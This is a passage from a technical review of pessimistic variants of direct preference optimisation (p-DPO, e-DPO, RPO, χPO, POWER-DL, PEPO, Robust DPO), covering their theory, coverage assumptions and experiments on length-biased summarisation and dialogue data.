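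The two methods differ when one comparison follows from others. Suppose annotators rank n responses, all equally likely under the reference, and label only neighbouring pairs. IPO can then reach its target on every pair, and the highest and lowest responses end up (n − 1)/τ apart. Proposition 7 shows what happens if the dataset also includes every comparison that the ranking implies. IPO then minimises

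Σ (n − i)(ig − 1/τ)², summed over i from 1 to n − 1,

where g is the gap between neighbours and n − i is the number of pairs that lie i places apart. The minimum is at g = 2/(nτ), which gives a total spread of 2(n − 1)/(nτ).

For three responses, the third comparison reduces the spread from 2/τ to 4/(3τ), as in the earlier example, which used a target of 1. For ten responses, the spread falls from 9/τ to 1.8/τ. The spread stays below 2/τ for a ranking of any length.

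The squared loss causes this contraction because it penalises a margin above the target as heavily as one equally far below it. The DPO loss that p-DPO uses has a very small gradient when the policy already orders a pair correctly by a wide margin, so the implied comparison changes little.

Fisch and colleagues checked this numerically on three responses, with β from 1 to 30 and α from 5 to 1,000. Adding the third comparison clearly changed IPO's solutions but had no perceptible effect on p-DPO's. A calculation for p-DPO at β = 1 and γ = 0.1 gives a similar result if the loss is a sum over comparisons. The total spread rises from 6.12 to 6.21, and the best response's probability from 93.8% to 94.0%. If the loss is an average, the third comparison reduces the weight of the other two, and the spread falls from 4.75 to 4.23, a drop of 11% compared with 33% for IPO.

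Whether the contraction is a defect depends on what the policy should represent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* explains that IPO's objective rewards a response for its average chance of beating a competitor drawn from a fixed distribution. That chance cannot exceed 1, so the spread is bounded. With three equally likely competitors, and a draw counted as half a win, the win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, which give exactly the narrower spread of Proposition 7.

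By this standard, the dataset with all three comparisons gives the answer IPO is designed to give, and the dataset of neighbouring pairs distorts that answer by omitting one comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimum as a function of the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution from which the compared responses are sampled. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the true margin between two responses does not depend on which other pairs annotators compared.

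## What did the experiments on distillation and pessimism find?

Fisch and colleagues tested their remedies mainly on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets with a misleading relationship between length and quality. The distillation methods clearly beat DPO and IPO when the training data favoured short summaries. The differences were much smaller in a second experiment, which used dialogue data with no added bias.

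### Training data that mislead about length

The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts, summaries of them, and human preferences between pairs of summaries. Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on these preferences and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle also scored the trained policies, so the labels and the final test reflect the same preferences.

The oracle tends to favour longer summaries. After the relabelling, a summary with at least 10% more tokens than its alternative won 61% of the time.

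The researchers then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share q of pairs in which the longer summary wins from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. This changes which pairs appear but not their labels, which still agree with the oracle. At q = 0.2, the shorter summary is better in four pairs out of five, so a model can learn from the data that brevity itself is good.

All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family. The policies first went through supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. The experiment compared DPO and IPO with distillation from one reward model (d-DPO) and with the three methods that use the forward-KL term (p-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO). The single reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs as the policy, while e-DPO used five reward models.

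To build the ensemble for e-DPO, Fisch and colleagues drew five subsets from each training set and trained one reward model on each subset. The longer summary wins 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the pairs in the five subsets respectively, so the models should differ in how they treat length. Rebalancing the data this way leaves fewer pairs to train on. At q = 0.2, the longer summary wins only 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs, so the 80% subset can hold at most 7,500 pairs and the 50% subset at most 12,000.

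The researchers tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100 for every method except IPO, for which they tried seven values of τ between 0.01 and 25. They chose the best value on a validation set, separately for each q. They scored each policy by the average oracle reward of its summaries on test posts, compared with the average for the fine-tuned starting model.

### Results at each level of bias

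Every method improved considerably on the starting model at every q. The ranking of the methods depended on the direction of the bias.

| Share of pairs won by the longer summary (q) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01); e-DPO is generally the best |
| 0.6 | no significant lead claimed for any method |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | d-DPO is the best and beats DPO and IPO (p < 0.01) |

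Only the row closest to the oracle's own rate of 61% has no clear winner, so distillation helped most clearly when the training pairs were unrepresentative. Its advantage did not depend on stopping the reward models after one pass through the data. They trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, which is more than six passes over 30,000 pairs, while the policies made a little over five passes.

p-DPO brought no benefit over the distillation methods. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself matters a good deal, and that a forward-KL term added to DPO cannot replace it.

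The p-values come from a Wald test, which divides a measured difference by its standard error. The error bars on the scores reflect uncertainty from the limited number of test samples but not the variation between training runs. Pilot runs suggested that the random seed made little difference, but the researchers did not check this for every method and setting because of the compute required. At their reported speed, one policy took about 28 hours on 32 chips, and seven values of β at seven levels of bias make 49 runs per method.

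The best β was larger when q was smaller, meaning that the policies did best by staying closer to the starting model when most of the winning summaries were short. Finding the best β requires a trustworthy validation score. If the oracle supplied that score, as it did the test score, every method had help that a developer with only biased comparisons would lack.

The choice of judge may also favour distillation. An explicit reward model trained on the oracle's labels, and perhaps started from the same pretrained network, could learn to reproduce the oracle's mistakes as well as its good judgements, and both would count as quality in the test. The score also does not separate length from other merits, so a policy could gain reward just by writing longer summaries if the judge favours them.

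### Which reward model the policy followed

To find out why the ensemble helped, Fisch and colleagues checked which of the five reward models had margins closest to the policy's own on each training example. Whether short or long summaries won most of the training pairs, the closest model was usually one trained on a subset in which the other length won. The policy thus learned from reward models with the opposite bias. At low q this moved it towards the oracle, which does not share the data's preference for brevity.

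A small calculation shows why the loss leads to this choice. Suppose that the better summary in each pair leads by 1 on everything except length. One reward model, trained on the 20% subset, adds 0.5 to the score of the shorter summary. Another, trained on the 80% subset, adds 0.5 to the longer one. The winner's lead is then:

| Pair | Model that favours short summaries | Model that favours long summaries |
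|---|---|---|
| The shorter summary wins | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The longer summary wins | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At the first training step the policy's margins are all zero, so its distillation error against each model is the average of the squares of these leads. At q = 0.2 the error is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.85 against the model that favours short summaries and 0.65 against the model that favours long ones. It would be 1 against a model whose rewards don't depend on length. The minimum is therefore the error against the model that favours long summaries, and each step towards that model reduces this error further.

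At q = 0.8 the two errors are reversed, and the policy follows the model that favours short summaries, which moves it away from the oracle. d-DPO has only one reward model, which was trained on data where long summaries usually won and so probably shares the oracle's preference for length. This would explain why e-DPO did best at low q and d-DPO at high q. It also implies that the ensemble corrects for the bias in the training data whether or not the oracle shares that bias. If the oracle had preferred short summaries, e-DPO would probably have done best at high q and d-DPO at low q.

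dp-DPO and e-DPO use the same forward-KL term, and e-DPO generally did better at low q. The extra gain there must come mostly from the five reward models, not from the penalty.

Fisch and colleagues also tried the ensemble of training checkpoints mentioned earlier, and it did not improve the results. Earlier checkpoints usually give smaller score differences, but a difference in scale alone adds little. If one checkpoint's scores were half as large as another's, training on them would have the same effect as doubling β, which the search over β already covered.

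A developer who already knows that length is the misleading feature could more simply train DPO or a single reward model on a balanced subset, without an ensemble. None of the six methods in the experiment does this, so the results don't show how much of e-DPO's lead comes from the worst-case objective and how much from the rebalancing. One advantage of e-DPO over plain rebalancing is that the policy can still train on all 30,000 pairs.

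### Likelihood curves and the strength of the penalty

In an appendix, Fisch and colleagues plot how the probabilities of the dataset's responses change during training, comparing DPO with p-DPO and d-DPO with dp-DPO. With the forward-KL term, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell less, and the forward KL grew less.

The effect appeared mainly in the KL divergence. The researchers computed the penalty on summaries sampled from the starting model, which come from a different distribution than the summaries in the preference data. The penalty therefore protects the dataset's preferred responses only indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

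p-DPO reduced the fall in the probability of preferred responses but had no advantage over the distillation methods in oracle reward, so keeping those responses likely was not enough to produce the best summaries in this experiment.

In the main runs, γ, the weight on the forward KL, rose steadily. For e-DPO, Fisch and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant γ at every level of bias, using the best β for each, and found almost no difference on the development set. This makes the method easier to use, but the weight may simply have been too small to matter. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a much stronger penalty.

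### Dialogue without an added bias

The first version of the work tested only one dataset and one kind of distribution shift, which it listed as a limitation. The journal version added an experiment on unaltered data from Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, which contains preferences between an assistant's replies. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large Google model, compared the policies' replies in pairs.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
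|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Fisch and colleagues describe the gains in unbiased settings as "modest but consistent". The gains are modest, but "consistent" seems less accurate, because d-DPO and DPO tied exactly when the judge compared them directly. e-DPO won 51.4% of its comparisons with DPO, excluding ties. It would take about 4,800 comparisons to put a lead of that size two standard errors from an even split, and Fisch and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these rates.

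The experiment adds a judge that had no part in labelling the training data. Neither remedy did worse than DPO on ordinary data, so a developer who suspects a bias but cannot confirm it could use either one as a precaution. This would require one extra reward model for d-DPO and several for e-DPO.

### Tests by other groups

As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated the length-bias experiment or tested dp-DPO. In a review of related work, Kim and colleagues credit the pessimistic version with improved robustness, but they cite the original study and do not test the method themselves. Two other groups used d-DPO or e-DPO as a baseline for their own methods.

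The controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest independent test of d-DPO. It resembles the Helpfulness experiment more than the length-bias one because it also used Anthropic dialogue data.

The only outside comparison with e-DPO comes from Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*. They object that e-DPO's need for a carefully constructed set of reward models limits its practical use. Their method, DRDO, uses one reward model and no reference policy. It adds to the policy a small output layer that predicts rewards, and trains it to match the reward model's score differences by squared error. A second term in the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy does not yet separate clearly.

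The summarisation experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, trained on TL;DR preferences. There were three training sets: all the pairs, about 10,000 clear pairs (annotators were confident and the summaries differed a lot), and about 10,000 close pairs. The policies then summarised 1,000 news articles, which the preference data did not include, and GPT-4o chose between the summaries. In a separate test, policies trained on UltraFeedback responded to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses.

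Nath and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of e-DPO with DPO, but both were tested against the same opponents. Lower figures in the table are better for e-DPO and DPO.

| Opponent | Opponent's win rate against e-DPO | Opponent's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DRDO, all pairs | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| DRDO, clear pairs | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| DRDO, close pairs | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Human-written summaries | 54.4% | 58.5% |
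| DRDO on AlpacaEval | 62.0% | 61.6% |

e-DPO did better than DPO in three rows and worse in two. Its largest advantage, 4.1 points against human-written summaries, is just under two standard errors if the two comparisons are treated as independent. The other differences are smaller and could easily be chance.

GPT-4o's judgments are also hard to reconcile with one another. DRDO and e-DPO did almost equally well against human-written summaries, losing 52.8% and 54.4% of the time. If one quality score per method explained all the results, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, DRDO would beat e-DPO in about 52% of direct comparisons, but GPT-4o preferred it in 78%.

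DRDO's large lead also doesn't count against distillation into the implicit reward. DRDO matches the reward model's scores with a separate output layer, so this part of its loss affects response probabilities only through the layers the two outputs share. In a test on 40 articles, the full method won 90% to 10% against a version trained only on the score differences, so most of its strength came from combining the two terms of the loss.

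e-DPO and DPO differed by 0.8 points on the close pairs, well within sampling error. These pairs should have given e-DPO its best chance to improve on DPO, because a single label is least informative there about which summary is better.

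## How do other pessimistic versions of DPO compare?

p-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO are among several methods that build pessimism into DPO. Most of the others come with a theorem about how many comparisons they need, and these theorems depend on coverage, which describes how well the responses in the training data represent those a given policy would produce.

### Coverage of one policy and of every policy

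Barla and colleagues measure the coverage of a policy π by

C(π) = average over prompts of Σ π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the training responses. The lowest possible value is 1, which a policy reaches if it equals π_data. Larger values mean worse coverage. In the toy case with responses a, b and c, suppose the reference policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) produced the data. A policy that always answers a has a coefficient of 1/0.45, or 2.2, and one that always answers c has a coefficient of 10. If c made up only one training response in a thousand, its coefficient would be 1,000.

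The coefficient C(π) limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when a policy moves away from the training data. If the model's root-mean-square error on the training responses is e, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its average error on the policy's responses by e√C(π). With e = 0.1, the bound is 0.15 for the policy that always answers a, and 3.2 for the policy that always answers c when c is one training response in a thousand.

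Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained policy comes close to any target policy π*, given a number of comparisons that depends on the target's coefficient, C(π*). Under an all-policy guarantee, that number depends on the largest coefficient of any policy. For an unrestricted language model, the largest coefficient is at least the number of possible responses, about 10^470 for responses of 100 tokens, so the all-policy guarantee requires too many comparisons to be useful.

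Over-optimisation happens when a policy moves to responses that the learned reward overrates because the data contain little evidence about them. An all-policy guarantee rules this out only by assuming that the data cover those responses too. Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained policy does nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover well, even if bad responses are missing from the data. If the reference policy produced the data, its coverage coefficient is 1, so the trained policy cannot be much worse than the reference.

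*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses this distinction to examine whether over-optimisation comes from missing information, which no algorithm could fix, or from algorithms that use the available information badly. A method with a single-policy guarantee is evidence that the algorithms are at fault. The paper also proves that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences, which need not come from any reward function.

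### RPO and the choice of what to imitate

Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), from Liu and colleagues, looks for the policy that maximises

min over r of { η (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) },

where L(r) is again the loss of r on the comparisons and E_base averages over the responses of a baseline policy. With the reference policy as the baseline, this is the objective φ from earlier. Once the maximum and minimum trade places, which Liu and colleagues' Theorem 5.6 allows for suitable classes of reward model, the problem reduces to minimising

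L_DPO(π) + ηβ E_base[−log π(y | x)].

The second term is an imitation loss. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so RPO is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on those responses. If the baseline were the reference policy, the loss would be the p-DPO loss with γ = ηβ.

The two baselines can produce very different policies. The table gives the exact minimisers for two datasets of one comparison each, with β = 1 and, for p-DPO, γ = 0.1. The true rewards of a, b and c are again 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy's expected reward is 0.675.

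| Comparison | RPO policy (a, b, c) | RPO reward | p-DPO policy (a, b, c) | p-DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | (0.863, 0.037, 0.100) | 0.88 |
| b beats c | (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.450, 0.549, 0.001) | 0.72 |

RPO moves all the probability to the preferred response. This works well when the unseen response is bad, but when the unseen response is the best one, as in the second row, RPO does worse than the untrained reference. p-DPO leaves the unseen response at its reference probability in both cases. It is therefore better to imitate the preferred responses if they come from a stronger model than the one being trained.

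The example also shows that RPO prevents the preferred response from losing probability but does not bound the margin. The rejected response's probability still goes to zero, because imitating the preferred response does nothing to prevent this, so the margin is still infinite.

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 bounds the shortfall in true reward against a target policy π. With high probability it is at most a constant times

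[ (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √log(M/δ) + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / √N,

where N is the number of comparisons, R the range of the rewards, M the size of the reward class, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C is a coverage coefficient for the target and the baseline together, which is one reason to choose the preferred responses as the baseline: the data cover them by construction. The first factor is 14 at R = 1 and about 22,000 at R = 5. The theorem also requires the true reward to belong to the class, and it sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight on imitation shrinks as the dataset grows.

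Liu and colleagues repeated two public training recipes, one for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and one for Gemma-7B on a smaller mix of preference data. They kept β and the other DPO settings unchanged and chose η = 0.005 using test data that they then excluded from the evaluation. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, with answers scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
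|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO had a win rate over DPO of 56% with Mistral and 54% with Gemma on held-out prompts. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about four points and either lead could be due to chance. During training, the preferred responses kept a notably higher probability under RPO than under DPO, but RPO's imitation loss raises that probability directly, so the difference is not independent evidence of better quality.

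### χPO and the argument that KL is too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* criticizes DPO with an imitation loss by proving that its single-policy guarantee can fail if the policy class is not convex, and language models of a fixed size do not form a convex class. The researchers found this surprising because an online method that reverses the sign of the imitation term to encourage exploration does not require convexity.

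Their own proposal, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes the penalty for leaving the reference. The χ² divergence, up to a constant and a scale factor, is

E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the policy's responses, is exactly the coverage coefficient when the reference policy produced the data. Penalising this average therefore keeps the policy to responses on which a reward model trained on that data is still accurate. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly. For a policy that always gives a response the reference gives once in a million times, reverse KL is 13.8, while the χ² penalty is 1,000,000.

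χPO needs only a small change to the DPO loss. DPO computes implicit rewards from log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. χPO replaces this with

φ(z) = z + log z

and limits the resulting margin to between −2R and 2R, where R is again the range of the rewards. The term z comes from the χ² penalty and log z from a KL penalty that remains alongside it. The logarithm is useful because φ then takes every real value, so any finite reward corresponds to a positive probability.

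Suppose a reward model overrates that one-in-a-million response by 3, gives every other response the same reward, and β = 0.1. Under the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by e^30 and produces it almost every time. Under the mixed penalty, z + log z has to rise by 30, from 1 to 31, so z is about 28 and the response's probability rises from one in a million to about 28 in a million.

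The new link function alone does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. If the only comparison is one in which a beats b, and β = 1 and R = 1, the policy (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) reaches the lowest possible χPO loss while giving c, the worst response, almost 99% of the time. The guarantee excludes such outcomes because it assumes that both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference policy. Under that assumption, the chance that c never appears in the toy case is 12% with ten pairs and about 0.003% with 50.

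By Barla and colleagues' account, the χPO bound on the shortfall is on the order of

e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / N),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. To achieve it, a developer has to know C(π*) when choosing β. Otherwise C(π*) enters squared. The policy class need not be convex, but it must contain the solution of the regularised problem.

### When the data come from another model

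Rashidinejad and Tian examine what happens if the training responses do not come from the model being trained. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking, both caused by chance in the labels of rarely compared responses:

- In Type I, a poor response wins a comparison by luck and the policy learns to produce it.
- In Type II, a good response loses by luck and the policy stops producing it, so training makes the initial model worse.

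Their Type II example is the construction described earlier, in which the reference was already the best available policy. In the Type I example, more than half of the training responses are the best ones, and a bad response appears about once. For any dataset size of two or more comparisons, they construct a case in which DPO, IPO and SimPO lose more than 0.15 in expected reward with at least 10% probability. The same holds for χPO with β up to 1/3. The Type I result does not cover DPO with an imitation loss, which fails in the Type II example.

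Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that penalties on divergence from the initial model do not create enough pessimism. If the initial model gives three responses equal probability, a policy that always gives the bad one has a reverse KL of 1.1 and a χ² penalty of 3. Both are small, even though the dataset contains almost no evidence about that response. Divergence from the initial model measures coverage only when that model wrote the training responses. The χPO theorem assumes that it did, so Rashidinejad and Tian note that their result does not contradict the theorem. They consider the assumption restrictive because many developers train on responses from other models.

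Type II is also a problem for pessimistic methods in general. They avoid responses with little evidence, which is a mistake if the initial model's best response is one of them. The usual theorems guarantee a policy as good as the best well-covered one, which may be worse than the initial model. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic objective avoids this problem if its reward set contains a good proxy for the true reward.

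Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, treats the two problems separately. It addresses Type I with an adversarial reward and a weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y), which replaces the divergence from the reference. The policy can then move far from the initial model towards responses that the data cover well. It addresses Type II by gradually changing the training labels so that the gradient fades for pairs there is little reason to trust. This mostly preserves the initial model's behaviour on those pairs. They report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard.

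### PEPO: agreement between several DPO policies

χPO has to know π_data, and nobody outside OpenAI can compute the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its responses in UltraFeedback. PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), from Barla and colleagues, does without them, and without a reward model:

1. Split the comparisons into L disjoint subsets of equal size.
2. On each subset, train a separate low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The loss is DPO's, with a positive amount λ added to the margin inside the sigmoid.
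3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after removing an arbitrary constant for each prompt.
4. Generate responses in proportion to these minimums.

Policies that train on different comparisons make different errors where comparisons are scarce. They disagree there, which makes the minimum low.

Nobody can normalise the minimums over all possible responses, but rejection sampling makes this unnecessary. One of the policies generates a response, and the sampler keeps it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by the probability that policy gives it. In the earlier example, where two reward models disagreed about A and B, the two induced policies were (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) and (0.090, 0.665, 0.245), so the minimums are 0.090, 0.090 and 0.245. If the first policy generates the responses, the sampler keeps 13.5% of the A's and every C. It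 accepts 42.5% of draws, and the accepted responses follow the distribution (0.212, 0.212, 0.576).

That distribution is the response-level optimum found earlier, so PEPO can also produce a policy with a lower expected reward than the reference under every member of the ensemble.

In the theory, λ depends on the counts. If one response beats another in w out of n comparisons, the trained margin is the log-odds of w/(n + 2), as though it had lost two more comparisons. One win in one comparison gives a margin of −0.69, and ten wins in ten give 1.61. This would remove DPO's infinite margins. But in the experiments, Barla and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1, which only shifts the margin, so the loss on a single label still has no finite minimum. They regard the minimum over the ensemble as the main source of pessimism and found that varying λ had little effect.

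Their Theorem 3.3 bounds the shortfall, which here includes the KL penalty, by a constant and logarithmic factors times

√( C(π*) e^R |X| |Y|² log(1/δ) / N ),

where |X| is the number of possible prompts and |Y| the number of possible responses. For large β there is a second bound that shrinks as 1/N. Neither requires knowledge of π_data or C(π*).

Barla and colleagues compare the three methods when the sets of prompts and responses are finite and C(π*) is unknown. Ignoring the dependence on reward range, the number of comparisons needed grows with C⁴|Y| for RPO, C²|Y| for χPO and C|Y|² for PEPO. At C = 10, the coverage factors are 10,000, 100 and 10, but PEPO has an extra factor of |Y|. That factor is enormous for language models, because the theorem treats each response separately and does not use similarities between them.

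The theorem also requires a much larger ensemble than the experiments used. For 100-token responses, the required size, L = 3.5 log(|X||Y|²/δ), exceeds 7,500, while the experiments used two to four policies. With three policies, the theory guarantees only that the lowest estimate for a given pair has at most a 42% chance of still being too high. The theorem therefore explains why the mechanism could work, but not why it succeeded with so few policies.

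The experiments trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then judged each trained model's responses against those of its starting model on the 805 AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped considerably. PEPO's win rate rose and stabilised when it used at least three policies for Llama and at least two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more policies lowered the win rates of Zephyr and Mistral because each policy then trained on less data.

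Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because win rates were often better at higher validation losses. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so sampling error on the prompts would not explain PEPO's leads. But the leads come from one random seed, and choosing the best epoch by test score inflates every method's results. The imitation baseline also differs from the RPO that Liu and colleagues tested, because it imitates both preferred and rejected responses to approximate π_data. Barla and colleagues describe PEPO's performance at 34 billion parameters as convincing, but they compare it with χPO and the imitation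 loss only on the two smaller models.

A small controlled test isolates the effect of not knowing π_data. Of three responses, the best made up 93% of the data, but the reference gave it a probability of only 0.00025. Its true coverage coefficient was 1.08, but χPO measures coverage against the reference and so treated it as 4,000. χPO avoided the best response, and PEPO found it.

PEPO is efficient to train but slow to sample from. With four policies on four chips, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61, with about the same total computation. The adapters add only about 0.5% to 1.5% to the model's parameter count. But full rejection sampling accepted fewer responses as training went on, until the sampler regularly hit its limit of about 16 attempts. A full AlpacaEval run then took about 80 hours on an A100 chip. Replacing the minimum with the average probability minus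 a tenth of the standard deviation raised acceptance to 80% and cut the time to about 4 hours.

For the main results, Barla and colleagues instead took the minimum separately for each next token and normalised over the vocabulary, which requires no rejection. A run took about 1.25 hours on the same type of chip. The model must still run once per policy for every token. The combined policy also exists only as a sampling procedure, not as a set of weights, so PEPO must be the last stage of training.

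### Robust DPO: a penalty from the comparison graph

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response its own range of plausible rewards. The estimate r̂(y) may be wrong by up to κ(y), and the policy maximises its expected reward, less the KL penalty, under the worst rewards within these ranges. The worst reward for every response is r̂(y) − κ(y), whatever the policy does. The optimum is then

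π_robust(y | x) ∝ π_DPO(y | x) exp(−κ(x, y)/β),

so a developer can obtain it by reweighting a trained DPO model.

Here, taking the minimum for each response gives the same result as taking it for the whole policy, because a single reward function in the set gives every response its lowest reward. But the objective does not subtract the reference's reward, so it penalizes uncertain responses more than Fisch and colleagues' objective does. If the estimated rewards in the toy case are correct, with κ = 0.1 for a and b, κ = 1 for c, and β = 1, robust DPO gives (0.610, 0.370, 0.020). When the reference's reward is subtracted, the optimum over the same ranges is (0.517, 0.383, 0.100), which leaves c at its reference probability.

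κ depends on a graph in which each response is a point and each line is weighted by the number of comparisons between the two responses it joins. A response has a large κ if few comparisons connect it to the rest. If 100 annotators compare a with b but only one compares b with c, the penalty on c is about nine times what it would be with 100 comparisons of each pair. The true rewards lie within the ranges with high probability if comparisons connect all the responses and the rewards are bounded. Ahmed and colleagues give no bound in terms of coverage.

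In a grid world with unevenly distributed comparisons, Robust DPO earned a return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and violated the constraints 73% less often. No comparison graph connects all the responses of a language model, so for the second test Ahmed and colleagues replaced κ with a score for how ambiguous a prompt is. This test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and Anthropic's dialogue preferences.

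Robust DPO left preference accuracy at 58% (confidence interval 48% to 67%). The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses grew from 21.97 to 23.05, which Ahmed and colleagues count as support for the method. But pessimism should shrink this gap, as it did in their grid world, and the test did not measure the quality of generated responses. The evidence for Robust DPO on language models is therefore very weak.

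### Can offline caution make later training worse?

All of these methods aim to produce a good policy from fixed data, but developers often continue with online reinforcement learning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline policy is an unsafe starting point for this online training. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each policy online on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The online training used the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as its reward, and accuracy on the problems served as the true reward.

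They measure damage by adding up the gap between the learned reward and accuracy, each divided by its initial size, over all periods of the run when the gap is positive. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

Sahoo and colleagues explain this by arguing that a high β makes the policy less random, so its responses become less varied and concentrate in a region where the reward models disagree, and online training exploits the disagreement. Their measurements support only part of this explanation. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, with a standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of randomness, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the responses at high β were slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

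The theory behind the first link has an error. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as β rises, but the derivative in their proof has the opposite sign. In the toy case, the entropy of the RLHF optimum rises from 0.04 at β = 0.1 to 0.82 at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 10, because a large β keeps the policy close to a high-entropy reference policy.

The damage measure is fragile as well. The gap was negative for most of each run, meaning accuracy had risen more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. At the lowest β, the gap reached about minus three million. This could happen if initial accuracy was zero, since the formula would then divide by roughly 0.0000001. The total ignores negative values, so it leaves out most of that run.

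β also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the offline stage. With three values of β, a perfect ranking has a one-in-six chance of arising at random, which does not support the reported significance level. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three values and one model family are too few to generalise from, and that their fitted curve passes through three points by construction. All three values also exceed the 0.1 that Barla and colleagues used for DPO and PEPO.

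The conservatism in this study comes from DPO's β rather than from a worst case over reward models. β penalises distance from the reference, regardless of how much evidence the comparisons contain. The online stage used an ensemble but maximised its average score, without taking a minimum or penalising disagreement. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the pessimism of e-DPO, RPO, χPO or PEPO. None of these studies tested whether policies from those methods are better or worse starting points for online training.

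### The methods side by side

The assumptions in the table are those behind each method's guarantee, and the costs are relative to DPO.

| Method | Where the pessimism enters | Separate reward model | Assumption about the data | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-DPO | Forward KL from the reference, added to the DPO loss | No | Comparisons cover the target and the reference | Samples from the reference |
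| e-DPO | Worst member of a reward set | Several | The reward set contains a good proxy for the true reward | Training and scoring with every reward model |
| RPO | Adversarial reward, reduced to an imitation loss | No | Comparisons cover the target and the imitated responses | Almost none |
| χPO | χ² penalty in the link function | No | The reference policy produced the responses | Almost none |
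| POWER-DL | Adversarial reward with weighted entropy, plus changing labels | No | Comparisons cover the target; responses may come from any model | Label updates during training |
| PEPO | Lowest probability across DPO policies | No | Finite prompts and responses, from an unknown source | Several model runs per generated token, or rejected samples |
| Robust DPO | Penalty on each response for scarce comparisons | No | Comparisons connect all responses to a prompt | No retraining, but reweighted generation |
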